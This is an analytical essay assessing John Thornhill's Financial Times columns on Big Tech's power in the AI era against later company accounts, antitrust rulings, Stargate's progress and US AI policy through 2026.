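# John Thornhill on the power of Big Tech in the age of AI

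## Thornhill's argument in his own columns

John Thornhill is the innovation editor of the Financial Times (FT), the London business newspaper, where he writes a weekly column on the impact of technology. One of his subjects is the economic and political power of a few very large American technology companies, and how AI affects that power. According to Media Focus, a podcast that interviewed him, he joined the FT in 1989, reported from Moscow in 1994 after the Soviet Union collapsed, and took his present post in 2016. He also ran the Paris bureau, edited the paper's Europe and Asia coverage, wrote for its Lex column and served as news editor and deputy editor, according to the notes for his interview on Keen On's *Episode 1925*. He founded Sifted, an FT-backed site about European start-ups, which Media Focus describes as an antidote to Silicon Valley culture. Thornhill also writes about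 subjects other than corporate power. *We are the gremlins in the AI machine* (2025), for instance, is a feature on a research paper by Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues.

Big Tech means the largest US technology companies, which in Thornhill's figures are Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Their size matters because frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at any given time) needs enormous amounts of compute (the chips and data centres that train and run the models). Buying compute is capital expenditure, or spending on lasting assets. Free cash flow is what remains after a company has paid its running costs and capital expenditure, and a company with plenty of it can keep building without persuading a bank or a government to pay.

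The traditional legal tool against companies that grow too strong is antitrust, the law against monopolies and agreements that restrict competition. Open-weight models and public AI also offer ways to use AI with less dependence on Big Tech. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model because its developer has released its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Public AI goes further because public bodies build it, control it and open it to the public.

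### The January 2025 column

In *Trump is becoming the technoking of America*, a newspaper column from the first week of Donald Trump's second term, Thornhill described a new closeness between the president and the technology billionaires, and suggested that the president was the senior party. He supports this judgement with scenes and quotations chosen to illustrate it, and quotes one market analyst and one antitrust writer. A researcher testing the claim would also have to look for cases that might count against it, which Thornhill does not do.

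He begins with Stargate, a plan to invest as much as $500bn in AI infrastructure in the US over four years, which Trump had announced that Tuesday. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, backed it with the software company Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The name comes from a 1994 film about travellers who pass through a wormhole into another reality. Thornhill opens by joking that the "AI superbubble" and Trump's re-election have fused, and that Washington is vanishing down a wormhole of its own. The word "superbubble" shows that he doubts from the first paragraph that the sums make sense, and he later quotes Elon Musk's jibe that the backers did not have the money.

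Thornhill then describes a scene at the White House, where Larry Ellison of Oracle, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank stood beaming beside Trump. Son repeated the president's phrase about a golden age, and Altman told Trump that they could not do this without him. Thornhill adds that other technology billionaires had been prominent at the inauguration, and concludes that they are "in thrall" to Trump.

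The title develops that idea. Curtis Yarvin, a blogger with a following in some Californian technology circles, has argued that democracy is finished and that a kind of techno-monarchy should replace it. Musk already called himself "technoking" of Tesla, his car company. Thornhill suggests that Trump, surrounded by "nerdy courtiers", may have become king instead of Musk.

Writing within days of the inauguration, Thornhill described what Big Tech could expect from Trump. The president wanted to restore American dominance over China in technology, especially in AI, and had already rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety. He also seemed intent on deregulating cryptocurrency and reversing Biden's antitrust agenda, which would give Big Tech even more freedom. The largest companies saw profits in defence, nuclear power and space, and were quick to applaud. The retreat from antitrust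 was still a prediction, and Thornhill worded it as one.

Thornhill writes that the five giants are already among the richest and most powerful companies in history and "need little help from Trump". To support this, he cites a forecast from the research firm Arete that their combined revenue for the year will exceed $2tn.

That makes the flattery puzzling, because the leaders of companies that need so little would seem to have little reason to be in thrall to anyone. Thornhill does not address this directly, but his text allows for the explanation that a company can be secure in its markets and still exposed to a president who decides which antitrust cases to pursue, who gets defence contracts and which safety rules survive. The people in his scene are also not from the companies in his figures, since none of Stargate's three backers is among the five giants whose wealth he cites. OpenAI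 in particular needed other people's money on a vast scale, which gave Altman much more reason to thank a president than Apple had.

The scene is also weak evidence of who commands whom. A chief executive can easily praise a president in public, whether he fears him or expects to use him. Trump benefited too, since the backers let him present $500bn of private investment as a vote of confidence in his presidency. Thornhill shows convincingly that both sides gained from the exchange, but the column doesn't include a case where their interests clashed, which a reader would need to tell which side had more power.

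Thornhill ends by suggesting that technology policy may depend largely on who has the best access to the president. On that account, companies compete for influence that the president grants and can withdraw. His view clearly differs from the familiar complaint that corporations have captured the state.

### Three checks on dominance

Thornhill writes that three things may yet check the companies' dominance, but he labels only one, the rivalry among the giants themselves. The other two are most likely legal action and the lobby for smaller companies, although he introduces the lawsuits as another dimension of that rivalry, so a reader could fairly count them differently.

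Richard Kramer, Arete's founder, makes the argument from rivalry and expects a contest between the tech giants in the style of *The Hunger Games*. For years each could grow largely within its own business, such as search for Google, online retail for Amazon and phones for Apple. Kramer thinks this no longer delivers enough growth. Because all of them are making enormous bets on AI, each has to attack what the others regard as their core businesses, in consumer hardware, cloud services, content and ecommerce.

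This is plausible, and competition among the five companies would help customers if it lowered prices or gave them alternatives. But it limits each company much more than the group. If only these five can afford to compete, all of them may become more entrenched against everyone else, and their combined political influence might not fall.

Thornhill gives two examples of legal action. Musk was suing OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they had used a "fake humanitarian mission" to dupe him and others into investing, and Microsoft had testified against Google over its search monopoly. Thornhill also cites Matt Stoller, who writes *Big*, a newsletter on monopoly power. Stoller argues that individuals, companies and states can bring their own antitrust actions even when the federal government holds back, because antitrust law was made for business leaders to fight each other with.

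Stoller's point is the important one because it describes a check that does not need a willing White House. Thornhill's examples fit it only loosely. The Musk suit, as he describes it, is about deceiving investors and has little to do with market power. Microsoft testified in a case that the US Justice Department and a group of states had brought. Its testimony shows one giant helping the government against another, but it does not show how far private plaintiffs would get alone.

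The remaining check is political. Some leading venture capitalists, led by Marc Andreessen, had been warning that large companies would use government against start-ups. They lobby for what they call Little Tech, which they credit with American supremacy in technology. Thornhill pairs them with the vice-president, JD Vance, a former venture capitalist who had supported antitrust intervention and mocked the idea that a free market cannot produce anything tyrannical.

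Thornhill founded a site about start-ups, but he does not endorse the Little Tech case. He reports it as something its promoters "claim", and he places Vance's support for antitrust in the past. Rivalry and private lawsuits can check Big Tech whatever the president thinks, but Andreessen and Vance could do so only by winning the argument inside the administration, where they compete with others for the technoking's attention.

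### Data and the power to exclude

A second column, "AI is the frenemy of freedom", deals with power over individuals. Benton Institute's *John Thornhill*, a list of his articles, includes its opening. Thornhill starts from events in the second half of 2022 and places them two years earlier, so the column dates from late 2024 or early 2025, close to the date of the technoking column.

The case concerns MSG Entertainment, which owns Madison Square Garden and Radio City Music Hall in New York. The company kept what it called an "attorney exclusion list" of lawyers at firms involved in litigation against it, used facial recognition to identify them at the door, and turned them away from concerts, shows and games. Thornhill notes that the lawyers sued and called the ban dystopian.

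Because of the list, security staff removed Kelly Conlon, a lawyer, from Radio City in November 2022, when she had come to a Christmas show with her daughter's Girl Scout troop. Her firm was suing an MSG-owned restaurant over a personal injury, but according to the Free Speech Project's *Madison Square Garden's use of facial recognition technology to bar certain lawyers*, she was not working on the case. Fortune (2023) reported that a lawyer who had held New York Knicks season tickets for nearly fifty years had gone to court, saying MSG had barred him and nearly sixty colleagues. State legislators proposed extending a long-standing New York law to cover sporting events.

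A venue has always been able to tell its guards to keep somebody out, but no guard can memorise the faces of every lawyer at every firm suing his employer. Facial recognition software compares each face on camera with stored images and flags a match within moments. A company with the right data, in this case a list of names and pictures, can then act on a grudge against a whole class of people, most of whom have done it no harm.

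The case is limited as evidence about Big Tech because MSG is an entertainment company. It had data, a recognition system and control of places that people wanted to enter, and it didn't need a frontier model or its own data centre. This widens Thornhill's subject, since AI can add to the power of firms well outside the five giants, and breaking up the giants would not by itself stop a venue from doing this. The word "frenemy", a friend who is also an enemy, suits a tool that can both check tickets and punish opponents. The people MSG excluded were also unusually well placed to fight back. Union organisers or critical customers on a similar list would have much less skill and money for a court fight.

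### From public remedies to rival powers

Thornhill proposed in an October 2018 article on KPMG's author page, *John Thornhill*, that companies should pay part of their tax in data. He argued that data companies were going to become "increasingly rich and powerful" and that the newer ones were especially hard to tax. Governments could use their share of the data to improve public services, and it might set off a new wave of innovation. Thornhill treats data as the source of the companies' wealth and proposes moving some of it into public hands.

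Thornhill has never opposed private enterprise as such. During the Covid-19 pandemic he wrote about internet access as a human right that billions of people still lacked, under a headline that also described it as a business opportunity. He also reported on Inrupt, the start-up through which Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, hoped to decentralise it and return power to its users. Both pieces appear on the Benton Institute's list.

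Thornhill (2023) made his strongest case for public control in *Keeping ultra-intelligent machines docile is the challenge of our age*, published on 20 April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The column started from the mathematician I. J. Good's speculation in the 1960s that an ultra-intelligent machine could design a still more intelligent one, and so on in an "intelligence explosion". By 2023 the founder of a leading AI company was telling Thornhill that it was no longer crazy to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine as capable as a person in all areas, by 2030.

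By then, more than 27,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to work on the most advanced models, and some wanted a complete stop. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other critics replied that talk of AGI distracted from existing harms, including the further concentration of corporate power. Thornhill told policymakers to take both groups' concerns seriously and to separate them by time. For now, according to the text on Today in the Markets, every regulator should work out how AI affects its own field and enforce existing human rights, privacy, data and competition rules.

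For the longer term, Thornhill backed a more radical proposal by the investor Ian Hogarth for an international agency to research AGI. It would be modelled on Cern, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund together. If the research happened there, companies would have no race to win. Thornhill called this "a smart idea", and said it was "madness" to believe that profit-driven companies alone would protect society's interests. He wanted a public counterweight to the companies and did not propose abolishing them. He conceded that it was hard to see how such an agency could be set up quickly. He also did not say whether the public would be able to use what it built, so his proposal overlaps with public AI but does not quite amount to it.

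Thornhill made a related argument about institutions in a column on foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many uses. He discussed a proposal from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centred AI for an expert review board, which would agree on standards for access before developers released their models. He wrote that democracy needed institutions for collective governance as well as openness, and that without those institutions it was "far from clear that democracy will win".

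In his January 2025 column, Thornhill still did not expect the companies to restrain themselves, but his idea of who might restrain them had changed. In 2018 and 2023 he had looked to the state to collect data, enforce rules and possibly own the laboratory. Those roles assume a government independent of the companies. By January 2025 he saw the American president holding court among their leaders, and the restraints he listed were rival companies, litigants and a faction of investors with a friend in office.

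Some of the difference may arise because Thornhill wrote one column in response to a debate about safety and the other in response to a White House announcement, and he never withdrew the earlier proposals. Still, he recommends no remedy in the technoking column and does not mention open-weight models or public AI. Although Stargate is a plan to build compute, he does not argue there that owning the chips and data centres is itself a source of power. He attributes the companies' strength to their revenue, profit margins and cash.

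## Company accounts and court rulings

### Arete's forecast and the 2025 results

In the forecast Thornhill cites in his January 2025 column, Arete also expected the five companies to spend $300bn on capital expenditure that year and still generate $430bn of free cash flow. With forecast revenue above $2tn, capital expenditure would be at most 15% of revenue and free cash flow at most 21.5%. Together they total $730bn, roughly the cash Arete expected the businesses to bring in after running costs. The companies would invest about 41% of that.

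Companies in that position have a large advantage in AI. A data centre costs billions of dollars before it earns anything, and a start-up has to raise that money from investors or lenders, who may want a share of the company or change their minds halfway. A company spending its own cash can start when it likes and survive being wrong for a few years. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also rent out computing power through their cloud businesses. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that this puts them in the best position to win, because AI developers need more and more computing power.

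The 2025 results differed greatly from the forecast. The table covers Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, which report by calendar year. The Amazon figures come from Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) Q4 2025 earnings summary* and Chain Store Age's *Amazon Q4 sales top Street; forecasts $200 billion in 2026 cap expenditures*, the Alphabet figures from Rivkin's *Alphabet Inc (GOOG:NASDAQ)*, and the Meta figures from the company itself (Meta, 2026). The last column divides capital expenditure by cash from operations.

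| Company | Cash from operations, 2025 | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Share invested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $139.5bn | about $131bn | $11.2bn | 94% |
| Alphabet | $164.7bn | $91.4bn | $73.3bn | 55% |
| Meta | $115.8bn | $72.2bn | $43.6bn | 62% |

(Amazon's free cash flow is a little higher than the subtraction suggests because the company counts the proceeds of asset sales and incentives.)

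These three companies together spent nearly $295bn, almost as much as Arete had expected from all five, and had $128bn left over. Charles Fitzgerald's running tally of the companies' spending, *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), puts the free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at $209bn for the twelve months to September 2025. Apple would have had to generate about $221bn, more than the other four together, to bring the total to $430bn over that period. Arete's forecast was therefore too low for spending and almost certainly far too high for free cash flow. Its revenue forecast looks much more likely to be right, since Amazon took in $716.9bn, according to Publishers Weekly's *Amazon Posts Record Results*, and Alphabet $402.8bn, according to Verdict.

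Profits are a poor guide to whether any of these companies is a monopoly. Alphabet's net income was about 33% of its revenue in 2025 and Amazon's about 11%, yet US enforcers accuse both of monopolisation. A company can earn a high margin because customers prefer its product, and a company with a thin margin can still exclude competitors. American law forbids gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means, and annual reports contain very little evidence of how a company gained or kept its position.

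### Spending in 2026

By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210bn in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. Their guidance for 2026 totals $720bn to $740bn, at least 2.4 times what Arete had expected five companies to spend in 2025. Fitzgerald thinks spending of a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. The four companies' free cash flow over twelve months fell from $209bn to $62bn.

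Three of the Big Tech companies no longer cover their investment from current cash flow. In the third quarter, free cash flow was minus $33.5bn at Amazon, minus $9.1bn at Alphabet and minus $2.1bn at Meta, but plus $18.6bn at Microsoft, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Microsoft spent less than planned only because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late.

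Alphabet nevertheless made a profit of $26.2bn in the same quarter. It pays for a server upfront, but its accounts spread the cost over the server's useful life, generally six years, so a building boom uses up cash long before it noticeably reduces profit. A European Commission fine and a build-up of chip inventory also reduced free cash flow. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet's capital expenditure was 121% of its operating cash flow. The company also sold $12.4bn of stock and $28.7bn of notes.

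This weakens Thornhill's claim that the five "need little help from Trump", which rested in good part on the cash they had left over. Less than two years after he wrote that, Alphabet was raising outside money on a vast scale, and its shares fell by more than 12% in a day after the October results. According to 王, the rating agency S&P expects free operating cash flow to be negative in 2026 and 2027 across a group that includes Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and to recover only by 2029.

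The companies still have an advantage over start-ups, but it now depends more on their ability to borrow. Investors placed over $100bn of orders for a $20bn Alphabet bond sale, a level of demand few companies could attract. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told analysts in October, "We can fund this plan." He may well be right, since Amazon's cloud revenue was growing by 39% a year. But lenders can stop lending, so giants that rely on borrowing rather than their own cash are more vulnerable to a loss of confidence than the companies in Arete's forecast were.

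### Rivals that depend on the giants

Thornhill's first check on Big Tech's power was rivalry among the companies, and there is plenty of it. Google now sells chips of its own design to outside customers, and its cloud revenue rose 103% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, against 48% for Microsoft's Azure. But all three big cloud businesses grew quickly, so competition had not yet reduced revenue at any of them. They have spent cash on competing, and much of it has gone to the makers of processors and memory chips, a shift that Semafor described in July 2026.

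OpenAI and Anthropic look like a more serious challenge because neither belongs to the five. The Economist's *Could AI's leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. OpenAI attracted them from scratch, against companies that already had the customers, the data and the money, which is hard to reconcile with the view that Big Tech's position makes entry impossible.

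The new leaders in AI depend on the companies they might otherwise displace. Prasad Krishnamurthy, a law professor at Berkeley, calls this a paradox in Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI's Future* (2026). Microsoft had invested roughly $13bn in OpenAI, whose models reached customers mainly through Azure. Amazon had committed up to $8bn to Anthropic and was its main cloud provider, and Google had also invested billions. These companies have reason both to let AI grow and to keep it from disrupting their older businesses.

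Amazon's accounts support him in one respect. Its profit for the first quarter of 2026 included a pre-tax gain of $16.8bn from its Anthropic investments. If Anthropic takes business from Amazon, Amazon's shareholders recover some of the loss through that stake. But dependence doesn't amount to control, and an investor with a minority stake may have little say over what a fast-growing company does. Krishnamurthy also warns against simply banning such deals, because Microsoft might then spend the money on its own AI systems.

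Big Tech companies have absorbed some challengers without a conventional takeover. Microsoft hired the leaders of the start-up Inflection AI and licensed its technology, and Krishnamurthy sees the same pattern in Amazon's deal with Adept and Google's with Character.AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, investigated these transactions but had brought no action by May 2026.

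Rivals have also kept going to court, with little result so far. In May 2026, the jury in Musk's suit against OpenAI, one of Thornhill's examples, found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, which left his accusation unresolved. Apple is suing OpenAI over trade secrets, with a trial due on 19 July 2027 (Sellers, 2026, *A trial date is set in Apple and OpenAI’s ongoing legal battle*).

Open-weight models are an alternative to the giants' closed models. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, writes in Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) that they are often cheaper and increasingly comparable in performance. But this alternative also comes partly from Big Tech. The Economist notes that Meta created the most popular family of open models in the West.

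Closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, according to research from MIT and Georgia Tech that Wheeler quotes. On those shares, they earned about six times as much as open models for each unit of use, even though cheaper models of similar quality should make it hard to charge a premium. Wheeler attributes this to lock-in. Developers build their products around one company's model, and rewriting them for another is expensive and risky. He adds that three companies control about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing. Someone who downloads a free model very often still pays one of the three to run it.

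Wheeler (November 2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that if the spending turns out to be a bubble, its collapse could strengthen the dominant firms rather than weaken them. He thinks a bust like those that followed the railway booms could let them absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. When investors pull back, a company that depends on their money has to sell itself or close, and the most likely buyer is one with profits from another business. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* also expects that a bust could lead to consolidation, although it suggests that open-weight models might survive the crash and give others something to build on.

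Wheeler is probably right about the start-ups, but a crash would hurt Big Tech too. At the end of September 2026 Alphabet had committed to $924bn of future purchases, according to a company statement quoted by Fitzgerald, and some of the capacity it is buying could be worth much less after a crash. But people would still search the web and shop online, so Alphabet and Amazon would have money coming in when OpenAI might not. How well the companies coped would depend heavily on how they had financed themselves before the crash.

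Jamison (2026), in *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress*, calls the warning that a handful of dominant firms will stifle innovation "mostly wrong". The speed of recent progress supports his view. But Thornhill is worried about power as well as innovation, and a few companies could advance the technology quickly while gaining more influence than a democracy should want them to have.

### What the courts have decided

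The second check was the law, and the legal record is much fuller now than when Thornhill wrote. Google has lost two cases. Sandeep Vaheesan (2026) gives the critics' account in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, as the institute he works for filed briefs supporting the government in both.

The first Trump administration and 11 states brought the search case in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly by paying Apple, Samsung, Verizon and others billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default on their devices. Apple alone received an estimated $20bn in 2022. The payments worked because most people never change a default, so even an equally good search engine could get very few users.

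The government wanted Mehta to ban the payments. In September 2025 he refused, partly because a ban would hurt the companies receiving the money and partly because AI had made Google's hold on search less secure. The second reason connects Thornhill's two checks in a way his column doesn't anticipate, because competition from AI gave the court a reason to do less. Yet Google helps finance Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers. If the new rivals turn out to be weaker or more dependent than Mehta supposed, neither competition nor the court will have done much to limit Google's power.

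The second Google case concerned the software that sells advertising space on websites. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had forced publishers to use its tool for managing ad space if they wanted access to its ad exchange, which they could hardly do without. In September 2026 she declined to make Google sell either product. She ordered it to open up its advertising technology, and the Justice Department praised that order but left itself free to appeal the rest of the decision, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

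The Meta case failed at an earlier stage. The FTC said that Meta had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to protect a monopoly, but in 2025 a federal judge ruled that Meta did not have one. Much of the argument is about how to define the market. The FTC defines it as "personal social networking services", roughly the apps people use to keep up with friends and family. Meta has few serious competitors in that market, but many if it includes every app that shows people videos. Meta told the appeals court that friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's news feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026).

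The FTC failed to prove that Meta had a monopoly in the market the agency had chosen, but the ruling leaves open how much competition Meta faces and how much choice users have. The FTC also brought the case years after the purchases, when people were using the apps quite differently. In October 2026 it asked the appeals court to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

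Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that the two federal agencies had tried three times to break up major technology companies and failed each time. Appeals could change that. In the search case, the enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the finding against Google but stop the company from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the whole verdict thrown out, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, more than six years after the case began.

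Amazon and Apple have not yet faced trial in their federal monopoly cases. The FTC alleges that Amazon punishes sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere, for instance by pushing their products down its search results. A judge in Seattle is due to hear the case without a jury from 29 March 2027 (Rhodes, *Price Fixing*, 2026), though Amazon has suggested that the date may have to move. Apple may avoid a trial. It made several offers to settle the Justice Department's 2024 suit over the iPhone, and by July 2026 the two sides were in early talks (The Irish Times, *Apple in early settlement talks with US justice department over antitrust case*, 2026). In October they were still arguing over documents.

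Thornhill's expectation that Trump would reverse Biden's antitrust agenda has come true only in part. The administration's settlement talks with Apple fit that expectation, and *Apple is in early settlement talks with the DOJ* (Constantin, 2026) describes an antitrust chief eager to resolve inherited cases quickly. But the administration is also asking for a tougher Google remedy and trying to revive the Meta case. In 2026, the FTC and 22 states also sued Amazon, alleging that it had secretly overcharged advertisers by more than $20bn (*FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*, Law360).

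Thornhill also quoted Matt Stoller's point that others can sue even if the federal government does not, and some are doing so. A Seattle judge has allowed some online shoppers to sue Amazon as a group over its pricing policies, according to Law360's *Consumers Win Partial Class Cert. In Amazon Antitrust Suit*. Private plaintiffs do better, though, when the government has already sued and won. Gannett, the Daily Mail and other publishers are pursuing their own advertising case against Google in New York, and their argument against delay relies on the strength of the Justice Department's victory, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

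Two articles by other writers in Thornhill's newspaper draw different lessons from the Google cases. Mark Lemley (2025), in *Competition law won’t break up Big Tech*, wrote a few days after Mehta's decision that every major US technology company had faced enforcement action in six years, and that little was likely to change. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The US ruled against Google’s monopoly*, had urged the European Union in April to take strong action against Big Tech monopolies. Both could be right, since Lemley was predicting what American courts would do and Acemoglu was recommending what Europe should do.

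Events since then favour Lemley's prediction and suggest that Europe would need more than fines. Alphabet paid a European fine of $5.2bn in the third quarter of 2026, about a tenth of its capital expenditure that quarter. An order that changes how a company does business could matter much more, but only if it comes while the market is still open to competition. Baer and Wheeler argue in *Too little, too late* that enforcement after the fact is too slow for technology markets. The search case supports them, because the government filed it before ChatGPT existed.

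### The comparison with Ford and Rockefeller

In 2026 The Economist tried to compare the power of the people behind AI with that of earlier American tycoons. It picked the five leading figures in each of 11 waves of technology over 150 years, from railways to the internet. It looked at their companies' peak revenue, employment and market value, and at their personal wealth and control of those companies. It then scaled the figures to the economy or population of the time. The magazine calls the result its best estimate, because it judged control subjectively and had poor data on many early fortunes.

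Henry Ford ranked first. In 1925 his company, which his family wholly owned, employed about 0.15% of the American population. John D. Rockefeller was richer, with a fortune equal to about 1.5% of American GDP, but had far fewer workers. Jeff Bezos of Amazon ranked fourth, Elon Musk eighth and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta eleventh. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI work, were in the bottom half.

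The ranking gives Thornhill some support, because the living men near the top owe their places mainly to shopping, cars, rockets and social media, and nobody had yet got there through AI alone. But counting employees suits carmakers much better than AI companies, which need few people and a great deal of computing power. If AI lets a company do the work of a large staff without hiring one, its owner's power will grow while his score for employment stays low. The AI leaders may also be years from their peak. Ten years after Ford founded his company, it was making about $1bn a year in today's money, while OpenAI had yet to make a profit at the same age.

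## What governments have done: tech leaders' influence and public AI

### Stargate since the ceremony

Thornhill opened his January 2025 column by doubting Stargate, the $500bn infrastructure plan. The companies behind it have built more than his jokes suggested, but much less than their own announcements imply. OpenAI had committed to securing 10 gigawatts (GW) of AI infrastructure in the United States by 2029, which is roughly New York City's peak electricity demand. OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had passed that target in about fifteen months.

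Much of the computing capacity that OpenAI has "secured" has not been built yet. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026), the company had signed contracts for 10GW. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks data centres using satellite images and public filings, counted seven American sites under development in *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Only the site at Abilene, Texas, was running, and Epoch AI put its capacity at 0.3GW that April.

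Abilene has grown quickly since. Oracle, which owns the chips, said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two were running by November and puts the cost of the whole site at $31.2bn. That is about 6% of the promised $500bn, and nearly half of the four years have passed. Spending at the other six sites would raise that share.

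The plan has also changed. Bloomberg Government describes Stargate as a "catchall brand" for OpenAI's data centre projects, and 2GW of the contracted capacity comes from Amazon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. OpenAI paused a British project, dropped a Norwegian one and gave up an expansion at Abilene, where Microsoft then became a partner in the neighbouring site. Two of the five giants have therefore benefited, Amazon by gaining business from Stargate and Microsoft by taking up what it left.

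Stargate's flagship site, at Abilene, was well under way before Trump had anything to do with it. Builders started clearing land there in May 2024, eight months before the White House ceremony, when Joe Biden was president. Trump may have made later sites easier to build.

### The policies Thornhill expected

Cryptocurrency policy went much as Thornhill predicted. The Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its suit against the exchange Coinbase in February 2025, and in July Trump signed the GENIUS Act, a federal law for digital tokens pegged to the dollar. The law imposes some duties on issuers, but the industry wanted it because it made the tokens respectable. Thornhill's prediction about antitrust was only partly right, since the cases against Google, Meta and Amazon have continued.

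The Trump administration loosened AI safety policy for over a year, then partly tightened it again. Officials renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit security flaws in software. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that this alarmed officials enough for the White House to reverse course. Google, Microsoft and xAI, Musk's AI company, agreed to let the renamed centre examine their models early. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* compares the resulting system to the one under Biden, which Trump had scrapped.

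### A seat at the table and a changed decision

A technology leader who gets a seat at a ceremony, dinner or summit has access, but he has influence only if a government decides something differently because of him. Thornhill's White House scene showed a great deal of access, which readers could easily take for influence.

Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had access to government leaders at the 2026 Group of Seven (G7) summit in France. The leaders treated them as peers, according to *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too*, a Bloomberg column by Gautam Mukunda published in The Star. Mukunda argues that power is zero-sum, so treating chief executives as equals leaves elected leaders with less of it. But he names no decision at the summit that the executives changed. Leaders may have invited them for information or publicity.

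An executive order on AI safety is a much better test of tech leaders' influence. In May 2026 Trump was about to sign an order creating some government oversight of powerful new models. He called off the signing while executives he had invited were already travelling to Washington, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order*. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* cites people who told the news site that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the venture capitalist David Sacks had persuaded the White House to drop the order.

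Less than two weeks later, on 2 June, Trump signed a version that gave the government 30 days with a model before its wider release, down from 90 in the draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Companies take part voluntarily. The National Security Agency and two other agencies are to build a classified benchmark to determine which models are capable enough for the review to apply.

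The opponents certainly got a delay and probably got a weaker order, but it is harder to establish how much of this they caused. A source told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation", as reported in *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). If so, Zuckerberg and Musk were urging him to do what he was already inclined to do. They still seem to have mattered, because Trump had been willing to sign until he heard from them and from Sacks. OpenAI supported the order, according to Semafor, so the episode shows some very rich men beating others in a contest for the president's attention, rather than a united industry dictating to him. This is close to what Thornhill predicted.

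Zuckerberg also helped shape the next step. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of the largest AI companies signed a set of voluntary safety standards. Trump said the companies would "self-police", with internal and external reviews, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Zuckerberg had begun thinking about such a pact at a White House state dinner the week before, according to Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (2026). If so, his access turned into influence within days, though Gold attributes the account of the dinner to a single unnamed source.

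The timing suited the companies. Two weeks earlier, Senate negotiators had been working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let Washington block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A promise that CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) describes as voluntary is much less burdensome than a law. But the Senate draft would also help the industry by overriding state AI laws. A House draft from June would do the same for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

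### Andreessen Horowitz and Little Tech

The political check, one of Thornhill's three checks on Big Tech, depended on Marc Andreessen and other investors persuading the administration to support start-ups. Senior White House officials regularly make their first outside call to Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, when they consider a move affecting AI companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). A former White House official told Bloomberg that the firm's chief lobbyist, Collin McCune, could veto any AI proposal. That may be an exaggeration, given the failure to stop the June order.

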